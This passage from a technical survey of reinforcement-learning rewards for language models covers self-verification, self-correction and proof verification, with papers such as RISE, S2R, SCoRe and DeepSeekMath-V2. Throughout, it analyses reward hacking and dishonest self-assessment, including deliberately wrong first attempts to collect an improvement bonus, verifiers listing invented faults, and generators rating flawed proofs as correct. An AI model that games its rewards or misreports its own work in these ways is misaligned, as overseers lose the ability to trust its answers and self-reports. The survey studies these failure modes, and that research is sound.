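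They first asked a language model to judge how relevant each question was, but it scored nearly every question about 0.9, including questions that led to the wrong verdict. They therefore used a test like the leave-one-out comparison in DecompRL. The judge predicts the verdict from the claim and the answers, without the document, and then predicts it again with one answer removed.

| Verdict with all answers | Verdict without this answer | Reward |
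|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

The necessity reward for the whole response is the lowest score among its questions. If the scores were averaged, high scores for several useful questions could offset a low score for a misleading one.

For example, a model might check the claim that George Orwell was born in India and won the Nobel Prize by asking one question about each part. He was born in India but never won the prize, so only the question about the prize is necessary, and the response gets 0.5 although both questions are sensible. If the model asked two questions that each showed he never won, both would count as redundant, because the judge could still reach the right verdict if either one were removed. A response to a claim with only one false part can therefore rarely earn the full reward. This does little harm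 in GRPO, which compares responses to the same claim, but the reward often doesn't distinguish a good set of questions from a padded one.

Another of the seven rewards in *DECOMPOSERL* is higher the closer the model's number of questions is to the number GPT-5-mini asked about the same claim. If GPT-5-mini asked three, then asking three scores 1, asking two or four scores 0.67, and asking six or more scores 0. This guards against padding more directly, but it assumes that GPT-5-mini asked the right number of questions.

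With all seven rewards, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 86.3% accuracy on nine familiar datasets and 69.8% on two that Roy Dipta and colleagues classify as outside its training domain. Removing the necessity reward lowered these figures by 0.1 and 4.8 points. The researchers conclude that necessity is the most important reward for generalisation.

The evidence for this is less clear than the 4.8 points suggest. The untrained model scored 68.5% on the two outside datasets when asked to reason step by step, so the full method gained only 1.3 points. The researchers tested removing each of five rewards, including the one for the number of questions, and each time the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The five drops add up to 15.6 points, so they can't be separate contributions to a gain of 1.3. Some of the variation may come from differences between training runs. LLM-AggreFact,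 one of the two outside datasets, is also listed as a source of the training data.

Gao, Liang and colleagues, in *DeCoRL*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, use a similar test for a fixed team of nine specialised modules. One module parses the problem, for example, another checks facts, and another does calculations. Each module's reward combines the quality of its own output with its contribution to the full solution:

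$$R_i = \alpha\, q(o_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\big[q(\text{all outputs}) - q(\text{all outputs except } o_i)\big]$$

Here $o_i$ is the module's output and $q$ is the score from a trained reward model. Gao, Liang and colleagues start with $\alpha$ = 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight.

Removing the contribution part lowered the 32-billion-parameter system's average score on RM-Bench from 80.8% to 76.1%. This benchmark tests how well a model judges answers, so the result doesn't show that the reward improves problem-solving. The same reward model supplies both parts of the reward, so a module that learned to exploit the reward model's errors could raise both.

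The modules' contributions can add up to more than the score of the full solution, although Gao, Liang and colleagues state that they can't. This limit is meant to prevent modules from getting too much credit. If a solution has two modules and needs both, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each contributes 1 and the total is 2. If the two modules do the same work, removing either one doesn't change the score, so the total is 0.

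Removal is also a poor test for computer programs. Deleting `full_blocks` from the counting program would make it crash, so `full_blocks` would count as necessary. But a pointless function that only returned its input would also count as necessary, as long as another function called it. DecompRL avoids this problem by replacing a function with other versions instead of removing it, though this comparison can't show whether the function should exist at all.

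### Keeping the planned lemmas in a proof

Parts of a solution can be checked more reliably when the solution is a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, because a program called a proof assistant checks every step. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a system in which a large model outlines a proof as a series of lemmas, smaller statements that lead to the theorem. A smaller model tries to prove each lemma, and a program assembles the pieces into a complete proof. DeepSeek uses these proofs as examples to teach a model to plan and prove theorems, then trains it further by reinforcement learning.

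The outcome reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek found that the model's proofs often departed from the lemmas in its plan, so early in training it added a consistency reward for including all the planned lemmas in the final proof. DeepSeek reports that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

This addresses a weakness of most rewards for plans, which can't detect when the solution ignores the plan. A program can easily check whether a lemma appears in the proof, but that doesn't show that the proof uses it. A model could prove a planned lemma and then prove the theorem without using it, and Lean would still accept the proof. The reward also discourages a model from dropping a lemma when it finds a shorter argument, which is a good reason to limit the reward to the early stages.

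### Errors in individual parts and errors between them

Lemmas are well suited to separate rewards because each lemma's formal statement specifies exactly what must be proved. Any valid proof of a lemma can replace another without affecting the rest of the solution. Lean can also check an outline that contains unproved lemmas by temporarily assuming they are true. If the outline passes and the model then proves every lemma, the theorem is proved. A failure can therefore be traced to either the outline or a particular lemma.

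Functions usually have looser descriptions. Suppose the plan for the counting program had left out the words "including both ends". One version of `count_range` might then include $b$, while another stops just before it. One version of `count_up_to` might rely on the end being included, and another on it being left out. Each version fits the description, but only two of the four combinations work.

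Testing each function separately couldn't show which version is right, because the fault is in the plan. The leave-one-out method handles this case fairly well. Half of all the combinations pass, and half still pass after any one version is left out, so every version has an advantage of zero. But the plan can still lose to a clearer one whose functions always fit together.

Decugis and colleagues checked how often the parts of a program interact in this way. They took 20 plans that had each produced at least one passing program, with up to four versions of each function, and treated a version as correct if any passing program used it. In 17 of the plans, every program made only of correct versions passed. Across all 20 plans, 859 such programs passed and 34 failed.

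These plans were probably easier than those for which separate parts matter most. About 62% of their programs passed, and plans with no passing programs were left out. The plans were also fairly small. The researchers tested every combination, and all 20 plans together produced only 1,376 programs, whereas a single plan with six functions would have produced 4,096.

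## Rewarding a model for judging its own answers correctly

An answer key, a test suite or Lean can detect a wrong solution during training, but a model in use often has to judge its own answers. Developers can reward it for judging them correctly. On problems with known answers, a program can score the model's judgment of a solution as easily as the solution itself.

### Solving a problem, then rating the solution

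Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) built such a reward into a method called RISE, which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in *Trust, But Verify*. The model first writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program gives each solution a reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the marked final answer is right} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the marked final answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if there is no marked final answer} \end{cases}$$

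The program then puts some of these solutions into new prompts. Each prompt contains the problem, the solution, the three scoring rules and an instruction to write a short critique and rate the solution 1, −0.5 or −1. The correct rating is the reward that the solution received. The program scores the rating like any other answer, so a match earns 1, a mismatch earns −0.5 and a missing rating earns −1.

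If the model answers the counting problem with 265 instead of 266, the solution receives a reward of −0.5. If the model then rates that solution −0.5, the rating receives a reward of 1. Solutions and ratings have separate advantages, so the model gains nothing by writing wrong solutions that are easy to reject.

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,500 mathematics problems, with and without the rating task. The table shows averages over five benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the solving accuracy, gives the approximate score a RISE model would get if it rated all its own answers as incorrect.

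| Model size | Solving, without rating task | Solving, RISE | Judging, without rating task | Judging, RISE | Judging, if it rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

The rating task improved judging by 23 to 48 points and solving by about one point or less, which could be chance.

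### Why the mix of right and wrong answers matters

The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved most at judging, but it would have scored slightly higher by rejecting everything. On AIME, where it solved 2.9% of problems, it judged 85.0% of its answers correctly, while rejecting all of them would have scored about 97%. The model trained without the rating task scored 26.8%, close to the 24.0% it would have got by approving everything. Much of the improvement may therefore come from switching from approving by default to rejecting by default.

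The models do show some ability to judge their own answers, however. On MATH-500, the model correctly judged 75.9% of its answers. It solved 54.6% of the problems, so accepting every answer or rejecting every answer would have scored about 55% at most. The two larger models also scored 8 and 12 points higher on average than they would have by rejecting every answer.

The same problem can distort training. Suppose 80% of the solutions are right and each correct verdict earns a reward of 1. A model that approves every solution earns 0.8 on average, while one that correctly judges 75% of right solutions and 75% of wrong ones earns 0.75, so training would favour the model that never checks. If half the solutions are right, approving every solution earns 0.5 and the model that checks still earns 0.75. The proportion of right solutions changes as the model improves, so developers have to keep rebalancing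 right and wrong solutions throughout training. Liu and colleagues do not mention balancing the solutions that RISE selects for rating.

The model can also compare two solutions. If one is right and the other wrong, it can't do well by approving or rejecting both. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models chose better among their own solutions when they compared them in pairs than when they scored each one alone. Scores given in isolation have no common scale, and models often gave high scores to plausible wrong solutions. Singh and colleagues also trained a model to solve problems and compare solutions at the same time. When it chose among several of its own solutions, its accuracy was 7 to 9% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning or after joint training in which it scored each solution separately.

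Rewarding only the verdict also leaves the written critique unsupervised. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives examples from an untrained verifier that correctly labelled an answer incorrect, then concluded in its written feedback that the answer was right. A reward based only on the label would give these responses full reward.

### Learning to solve by learning to judge

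*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the reward for solving problems. At each training step, the model writes several solutions per problem, and a program labels them right or wrong. The program discards malformed solutions and problems for which every solution is wrong, then picks equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from a wide range of problems. The model judges each one, and GRPO rewards only correct verdicts.

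The table compares this method with ordinary training on solving problems, and with a version that alternates between solving problems and having the model judge its own answers. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
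| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and wrote much shorter solutions.

One possible reason is that judging an answer often involves solving the problem again. If a model works out that the answer is 266 and therefore rejects 265, the reward for the verdict also reinforces the steps that led to 266. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the model learns to notice its own errors, though the two explanations could both be true. Their evidence comes from a test in which GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems. The model trained to judge answers recovered from these mistakes more often than the model trained to solve problems.

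Ordinary training seems to have achieved little, which weakens the comparison. After training on solving, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% on MATH-500, while Liu and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same model with no extra training. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 59.6% with the training and 61.0% without it. The two groups used different prompts and sampling settings, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a model may not need to get much better at solving to match this baseline.

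The alternating schedule is more promising than RISE's approach of mixing both tasks into every training step. In the same experiments, alternating beat training on solving alone by 0.9 to 2.5 points at all three model sizes. Mixing raised the smallest model's score by 0.9 points, left the middle one's unchanged, and lowered the largest one's by 1.7.

### When trying again after a failed check helps

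A model that can judge its answers can also reject one and try again. Suppose it solves a problem with probability $p$, accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong answers with probability $b$, and keeps trying until it accepts one. On any attempt, it accepts a right answer with probability $pa$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)b$. Otherwise it starts again, with probability $R = 1 - pa - (1-p)b$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it ends with a right answer is

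$$pa\,(1 + R + R^2 + \cdots) = \frac{pa}{1-R} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

A model that is right 40% of the time and accepts 90% of its right answers has a final accuracy of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75 if it accepts 20% of its wrong answers ($b = 0.2$). If it accepts 90% of them ($b = 0.9$), its final accuracy is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4, the same as without checking.

Equivalently, checking multiplies the odds of a right answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $a/b$. It therefore helps whenever the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, even if it misjudges many answers.

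Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved a version of this for multi-step solutions in which the model checks each step and retries those it rejects. Retrying maintains or improves accuracy if and only if the false rejection and false acceptance rates sum to at most 1. The false rejection rate is $1-a$ and the false acceptance rate is $b$, so the condition is $b \le a$.

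Checking can help a lot in long solutions. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, it raises the accuracy of each step from 90% to about 97.6%, and the accuracy of a ten-step solution from about 35% to about 78%.

The theorem assumes an unlimited number of attempts. The average number needed per step is

$$\frac{1}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

With $p = 0.4$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, the expected number of attempts is about 2.1. Halving both acceptance rates doubles that number but leaves final accuracy at 75%. A model that rejects every answer never finishes, even though 60% of its judgments would be correct.

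This drawback may explain a result from Yu and colleagues, who trained tiny models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles. They first used supervised training to teach the models to check steps, which improved the smaller models' multiplication even when the checks were switched off. They then applied GRPO with only an outcome reward. In multiplication, false rejections became rarer but false acceptances became more common, so the models had become more lenient rather than better at checking. Yu and colleagues point out that false rejections use up the models' limited attempts, which makes leniency an easy way to earn more reward. It is unclear whether this also applies to large language models.

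The least realistic assumption is that attempts are independent. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 80% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average accuracy is still 40%, and $a$ and $b$ are still 0.9 and 0.2. Retrying raises accuracy to about 95% on the first half but leaves it at zero on the second, where the model retries until it accepts a wrong answer. Overall accuracy is then 47%, below the 75% the formula predicts. Yu and colleagues also show that the condition for retrying to help becomes stricter when a rejection makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

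### Rewarding each attempt and each check

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, taught models to repeat this cycle of solving and checking within one response. The model stops if it judges its answer correct and otherwise tries again.

Ma and colleagues began with supervised training on about 3,000 to 4,600 examples with up to four attempts each. Existing models tended to check an answer by solving the problem again, so they chose examples that test the answer directly. For instance, if the problem asks which number gives 39 when doubled and added to 27, the model checks the answer 6 by calculating 27 + 12 = 39.

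They then compared two rewards. The outcome reward gives the whole response 1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. The process reward scores each solution and each check separately, giving 1 if the solution or the check's verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Adding up the process rewards would let a model make a deliberate mistake at the start without lowering its total reward. A right solution followed by a correct check earns 2. A wrong solution, a correct rejection, a right solution and a correct check also earn −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. S2R avoids this by giving each solution or check only its own reward, and comparing that reward with those of others that follow the same sequence of earlier successes and failures.

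The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Measure | Supervised training only | With process reward | With outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 61.6% | 74.6% | 66.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 66.8% | 64.8% | 70.1% |
| Accepted answers that were right | 84.9% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 6.5% | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| Right first answers spoiled | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
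| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | 59.3% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

The process reward made the model's verdicts much more accurate, but its final answers were no better than with the outcome reward. The model rejected a slightly smaller share of wrong answers, so the improvement came from approving more right answers. An unbalanced reward for verdicts would favour approval, because most of the model's answers were right.

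The result was similar for the other two models. Average accuracy was 44.2% with the process reward and 44.1% with the outcome reward for Qwen2-7B, and 38.2% and 40.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ma and colleagues suggest that the process reward suits weaker models, but it did worse than the outcome reward on Llama, which had the lowest accuracy after supervised training.

These results also show that retries are far from independent. With the outcome reward, the model rejected 70.1% of wrong answers, and 87.9% of the answers it accepted were right. The second figure corresponds to the final accuracy in the retry formula. If the model's attempts were independent, it should have corrected about 62% of its wrong first answers, but it corrected only 13.6%. The percentages fit a test of 500 problems in which the model corrected 12 of 88 wrong first answers and changed 4 of 412 right ones to wrong ones,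 which would be a net gain of 8 problems, or 1.6 points. Recognising a wrong answer seems to help much less when the model can't produce a better one.

### A bonus for improving on the first attempt

S2R built on SCoRe, an earlier Google DeepMind method that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In SCoRe, the model answers a problem, is told in a fixed instruction that there might be an error, and answers again. It isn't asked to judge whether its first answer was correct.

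Without training in self-correction, Gemini 1.5 Flash became less accurate when it revised its answers to MATH problems. It answered 52.6% of them correctly on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of problems and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

Rewarding both answers for being correct doesn't solve this, because the model can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. To make correction more attractive, SCoRe adds a bonus for improvement. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for right attempts and 0 for wrong ones, the total reward for both attempts is

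$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) used $\alpha = 10$ when retraining SCoRe as a baseline. The totals are then as follows.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |

A model that can solve the counting problem on its first attempt could earn 11 instead of 2 by writing 265 first and 266 second. The total equals $(1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$, so a correct first attempt lowers it whenever $\alpha$ is greater than 1.

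SCoRe guards against this by training in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model practises correcting its usual mistakes. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds the bonus, with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model.

The penalty alone may not be enough. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* gives it a weight of 0.01 in the second stage. If the original model would make a particular slip once in a thousand times, making it every time adds a penalty of about 0.01 × ln 1000, or 0.07, which is tiny compared with the extra 9 points of reward.

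A more reliable protection is to apply the bonus only to the tokens of the second attempt, so that it does not reinforce wrong first attempts. By the time the second attempt begins, $r_1$ is fixed, so subtracting it does not change which second attempt is best. On average, the bonus then works like a larger weight on getting the second attempt right.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. The model's second attempts scored 11.2 points below its first attempts before training and about 4.4 points above them afterwards. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the model no longer making its answers worse.

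SCoRe doesn't seem to work well for very small models. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), the reward quickly fell to zero with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The paper suggests that all-or-nothing rewards are part of the cause, and instead rewards the model for passing more tests on the second attempt than on the first. This rewards partial progress, but a poor first attempt still leaves more room for improvement.

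### Rewarding useful reflection

Models that write long chains of thought often check themselves partway through a solution, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me double check". Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, call such a check superficial if it doesn't lead to a meaningful correction or a better result. They measure how common useful checks are with the effective reflection ratio, which is the share of reflection phrases that appear in correct responses:

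$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is the number of reflection phrases in response $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a ratio of 0.26, although 55.6% of its responses were correct.

The other 74% of the checks were not necessarily superficial. These figures imply that wrong responses contained about 3.6 times as many reflection phrases as correct ones, but a model that sensibly kept checking when stuck would also produce this pattern. Conversely, an empty "wait" in a correct response counts as effective. The share of checks counted as effective also rises with accuracy, even if the checks stay the same.

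Wang and colleagues trained models in two stages. They first had the model critique its own solutions and fine-tuned it on the critiques that ended in the right answer. They then used GRPO with a reward for reflection, in which a language model such as GPT-4o scores the whole response from 0 to 10. The score depends on whether the checks are truthful, constructive, specific, thorough and informative. A response that rejects a correct step or approves a wrong one scores at most 2. Repeating the same faulty reasoning scores 3 to 5, finding and fixing an error scores 6 to 8, and checking by a different method or finding a much shorter solution scores 9 or 10.

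This scale has a weakness like that of SCoRe's bonus. A model that makes an error and fixes it can earn up to 8, while it's unclear what score a correct solution with a brief, accurate check would get. The model might learn to make errors in order to correct them. Combining the score with an outcome reward, as Wang and colleagues do, wouldn't prevent this, since the final answer would still be right.

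The table shows averages over four benchmarks in mathematics and science.

| Model | Measure | Before training | After fine-tuning on critiques | After reflection reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Accuracy | 47.2% | 47.3% | 50.7% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | ERR | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy | 58.5% | 61.7% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ERR | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

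The last stage raised the accuracy of both models by 3.4 points, but this includes the effect of the outcome reward. Wang and colleagues tested the two rewards separately only for the smaller model on AIME 2024. During training, accuracy levelled off at about 42 to 44% with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with both. However, they report a final accuracy of 44.2% for this model on the same benchmark, hardly better than with either reward alone.

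The 7-billion-parameter model was also tested on correcting another model's answers to AIME 2024, of which 23.3% were right. Its corrections lowered accuracy to 20.0% before training and raised it to 50.0% after both training stages. This is a large improvement, but the trained model does better, at 63.1%, when it solves the problems without seeing the other model's answers.

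## Rewarding honest self-assessment where there is no answer key

RISE, S2R and similar methods score a model's judgment of its own answer by comparing that answer with a known one. A proof in ordinary mathematical language or a response to a request for three bullet points about Paris has no final number to compare. For such tasks, the reward for honest self-assessment has to come from another judge, whose mistakes affect the reward.

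### A verifier that invents faults

The AI company DeepSeek trained a judge of this kind for proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests, had an existing model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The researchers then used GRPO to train a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds, and gives a score. If the mathematicians' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is

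$$R = \text{format} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where the format term is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

This reward ignores the verifier's list of faults. Suppose a proof for the counting problem rounds 266.67 down to 266 without justification, and the mathematicians score it 0. A verifier that also gives 0, but lists a correct earlier multiplication as the fault, earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues recognised that their verifier could exploit this by inventing faults in any flawed proof. A model that later uses the list to revise its proof might then change a sound step and leave the real error in place.

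Their remedy was meta-verification, which means checking whether the faults that a verifier reports exist and justify its score. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek used the ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier. Its rating $m$ of an analysis multiplies the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = \text{format} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \times m$$

On held-out proofs, the average rating from the meta-verifier rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-verifier had also supplied the reward. New ratings by mathematicians would have been a better test.

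Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, which seems right, since the report tells the checker where to look. But checking reported faults can't reveal the ones the verifier missed, and only the mathematicians' scores penalise the verifier for missing them.

### Rewarding a model for admitting its errors

DeepSeek then trained a proof generator, with the verifier's score as its reward. When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for the self-assessment:

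$$R = \text{format} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \times m$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score $s$ for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives its own proof, and $m$ is now the rating of the generator's written analysis. If the analysis is sound ($m = 1$), the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score | Generator gives itself 1 | Generator gives itself 0.5 | Generator gives itself 0 |
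|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In each row, the generator's reward is highest when its self-assessment agrees with the verifier. A better proof also always receives a higher reward than a worse one, whatever the self-assessment, so the generator cannot increase its reward by writing a flawed proof and then reporting the flaws. SCoRe's bonus for improving on a first attempt lacks this protection. If every proof in a group is fatally flawed, only the self-assessments can make the rewards differ, so the hardest problems train the generator to report that its proofs failed.

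However, the rows depend on the verifier's score, which may be wrong. If the verifier misses the unjustified rounding in the counting proof, a generator that rates the proof perfect gets a reward of 1.00, and one that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 gets 0.76. Suppose the verifier catches a given kind of flaw with probability $q$, scoring the proof 0 when it does and 1 when it doesn't. Reporting such a flaw then adds $0.24q$ to the average reward, and rating the proof perfect adds $0.24(1-q)$. Honest self-assessment therefore gets the higher average reward only if the verifier catches that kind of flaw more than half the time.

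DeepSeek's instructions to the generator include the marking scheme and a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" The warning isn't true for flaws that the verifier misses.

### Results and who graded them

Mathematicians graded some of DeepSeek's results, and the system's own verifier graded others.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematicians |
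| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Mathematicians |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points | Mathematicians |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | Mathematicians |
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Own verifier |
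| 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist | Scores rose over up to seven rounds of revision | Own verifier |

The contest results are impressive, given that the highest human score on that Putnam was 90, but they took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. In every round, it revised each of the 64 best proofs eight times, using a different analysis each time. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks, so it could write more than 8,000 revised proofs per problem.

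On the IMO shortlist problems, the generator revised its proof until it gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Scores improved with more attempts, and among 32 parallel runs, the proofs that the generator rated highest scored well above average. This suggests that its self-assessments are informative. But DeepSeek had trained the generator from a copy of the verifier's weights, so the two may miss the same flaws, which would inflate both the self-assessment and the grade. The same problem weakens the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini, which were not trained to satisfy this verifier.

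The most direct evidence of honesty is that the generator "typically" identified the real faults in its proofs when it didn't fully solve a problem. There were only four such problems in the three contests.

These results do not isolate the effect of the self-assessment reward. Shao and colleagues do not report training a generator without $R_Z$, with different reward weights, or against a verifier that had not gone through meta-verification. The high scores could come mostly from a good verifier and heavy search.

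In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek also stopped using human labels. A program generated many analyses of each new proof and used meta-verification to check the faults they reported. If meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received 1. Generating more analyses helps catch flaws that are hard to spot. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the verifier cannot recognise the flaw at all, the flawed proof is labelled correct and used in training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but give no figures.

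### Later tests of meta-verification

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) make one of the missing comparisons in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to verify university-level proofs, first rewarding only the verdict and then rewarding the analysis as well. The table shows the results on 94 held-out proofs as they added further components. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

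| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and analysis | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired, valid proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting only if eight checks agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

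Rewarding the analysis raised the rejection of invalid proofs by 4.8 points, or at most about five proofs in a set of 94. Adding valid proofs to balance the training data improved Balanced F1 by 12.7 points, nearly five times as much as rewarding the analysis. The meta-verifier's task was also easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, because it compared each analysis with one written by an expert.

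The same work shows how often models reach the right verdict for a poor reason. On a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but it did so with an analysis that matched the experts' for only 55.1% of all the invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with wrong or incomplete reasons, and a reward based only on the verdict would have rewarded those too.

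Four of the 11 models Kong and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, rejected fewer than half of the invalid proofs. If one of those four were the judge, DeepSeek's formula would on average reward a model more for hiding a flaw than for admitting it. Kong and colleagues chose proofs that are hard to judge, and a specially trained verifier should do better, but Shao and colleagues don't report how many flawed proofs their verifier accepts.

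Verdicts can improve a lot without meta-verification. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, rewarded only the verdict and found that training sometimes collapsed. A verifier that guesses is right about half the time, so responses full of repeated phrases and abrupt conclusions still earned rewards and became more common. Severe degradation often followed within five to ten training steps of such text appearing. The researchers had a language model look for these symptoms and withheld the reward when it found any. They also changed how training weights responses of different lengths, because GRPO reinforced short responses too strongly, and early in training these tended to approve the proof. Their 32-billion-parameter verifier improved from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs, although nothing in its reward checked whether the faults it reported were real.

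Meta-verification, then, seems useful but not essential for accurate verdicts. The case for it is stronger when another model will act on the reported faults, but nobody has yet measured how much it helps there.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, applied meta-verification to images. Their verifier decides whether an image matches a description and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the faulty region. A program scores the box by its overlap with a correct one:

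$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area covered by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by either box}}$$

If the correct box is a 10 × 10 square and the verifier draws one of the same size shifted sideways by 5, the two boxes share an area of 50 and together cover 150, so the score is 1/3.

The paper compared boxes marking the fault in an image with written explanations, which a language model judged against reference explanations. Its main finding is that boxes beat text, but accuracy was practically identical on ViVerBench, a test of image verification (66.1% with boxes and 66.2% with text for one model, 67.1% and 67.0% for another). The real advantage of boxes is speed, because a program scores a box about a thousand times faster than a language model judges an explanation. This shortened each training step by about a fifth. A box also leaves no room for persuasive but false reasons. However, this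 reward needs a correct box for every faulty training image, so it still depends on an answer key for the location of the fault.

The researchers also tested multiplying the rewards for the verdict and the fault, as DeepSeek does. Under a product, a verifier with the wrong verdict learns nothing about locating the fault, which is the usual drawback of a gate. When they instead trained on verdicts and boxes as separate tasks, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for the other. These gains are small, and the separate version also gave the models extra practice at drawing boxes.

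### When the model being trained is also the judge

DeepSeek's verifier stays fixed while the generator trains, so the generator can't raise its reward by making the verifier more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, 2026) studies what happens when one model both generates and verifies, and training changes both abilities at once.

The task was to follow instructions with several requirements. A language model first turned each instruction into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. For a request for bullet points about Paris, the questions might be whether there are exactly three, whether each is about Paris, and whether the response avoids the word "travel". A judge answered each question separately, and the basic reward was the share of requirements met, so a response that met two of the three would earn 2/3.

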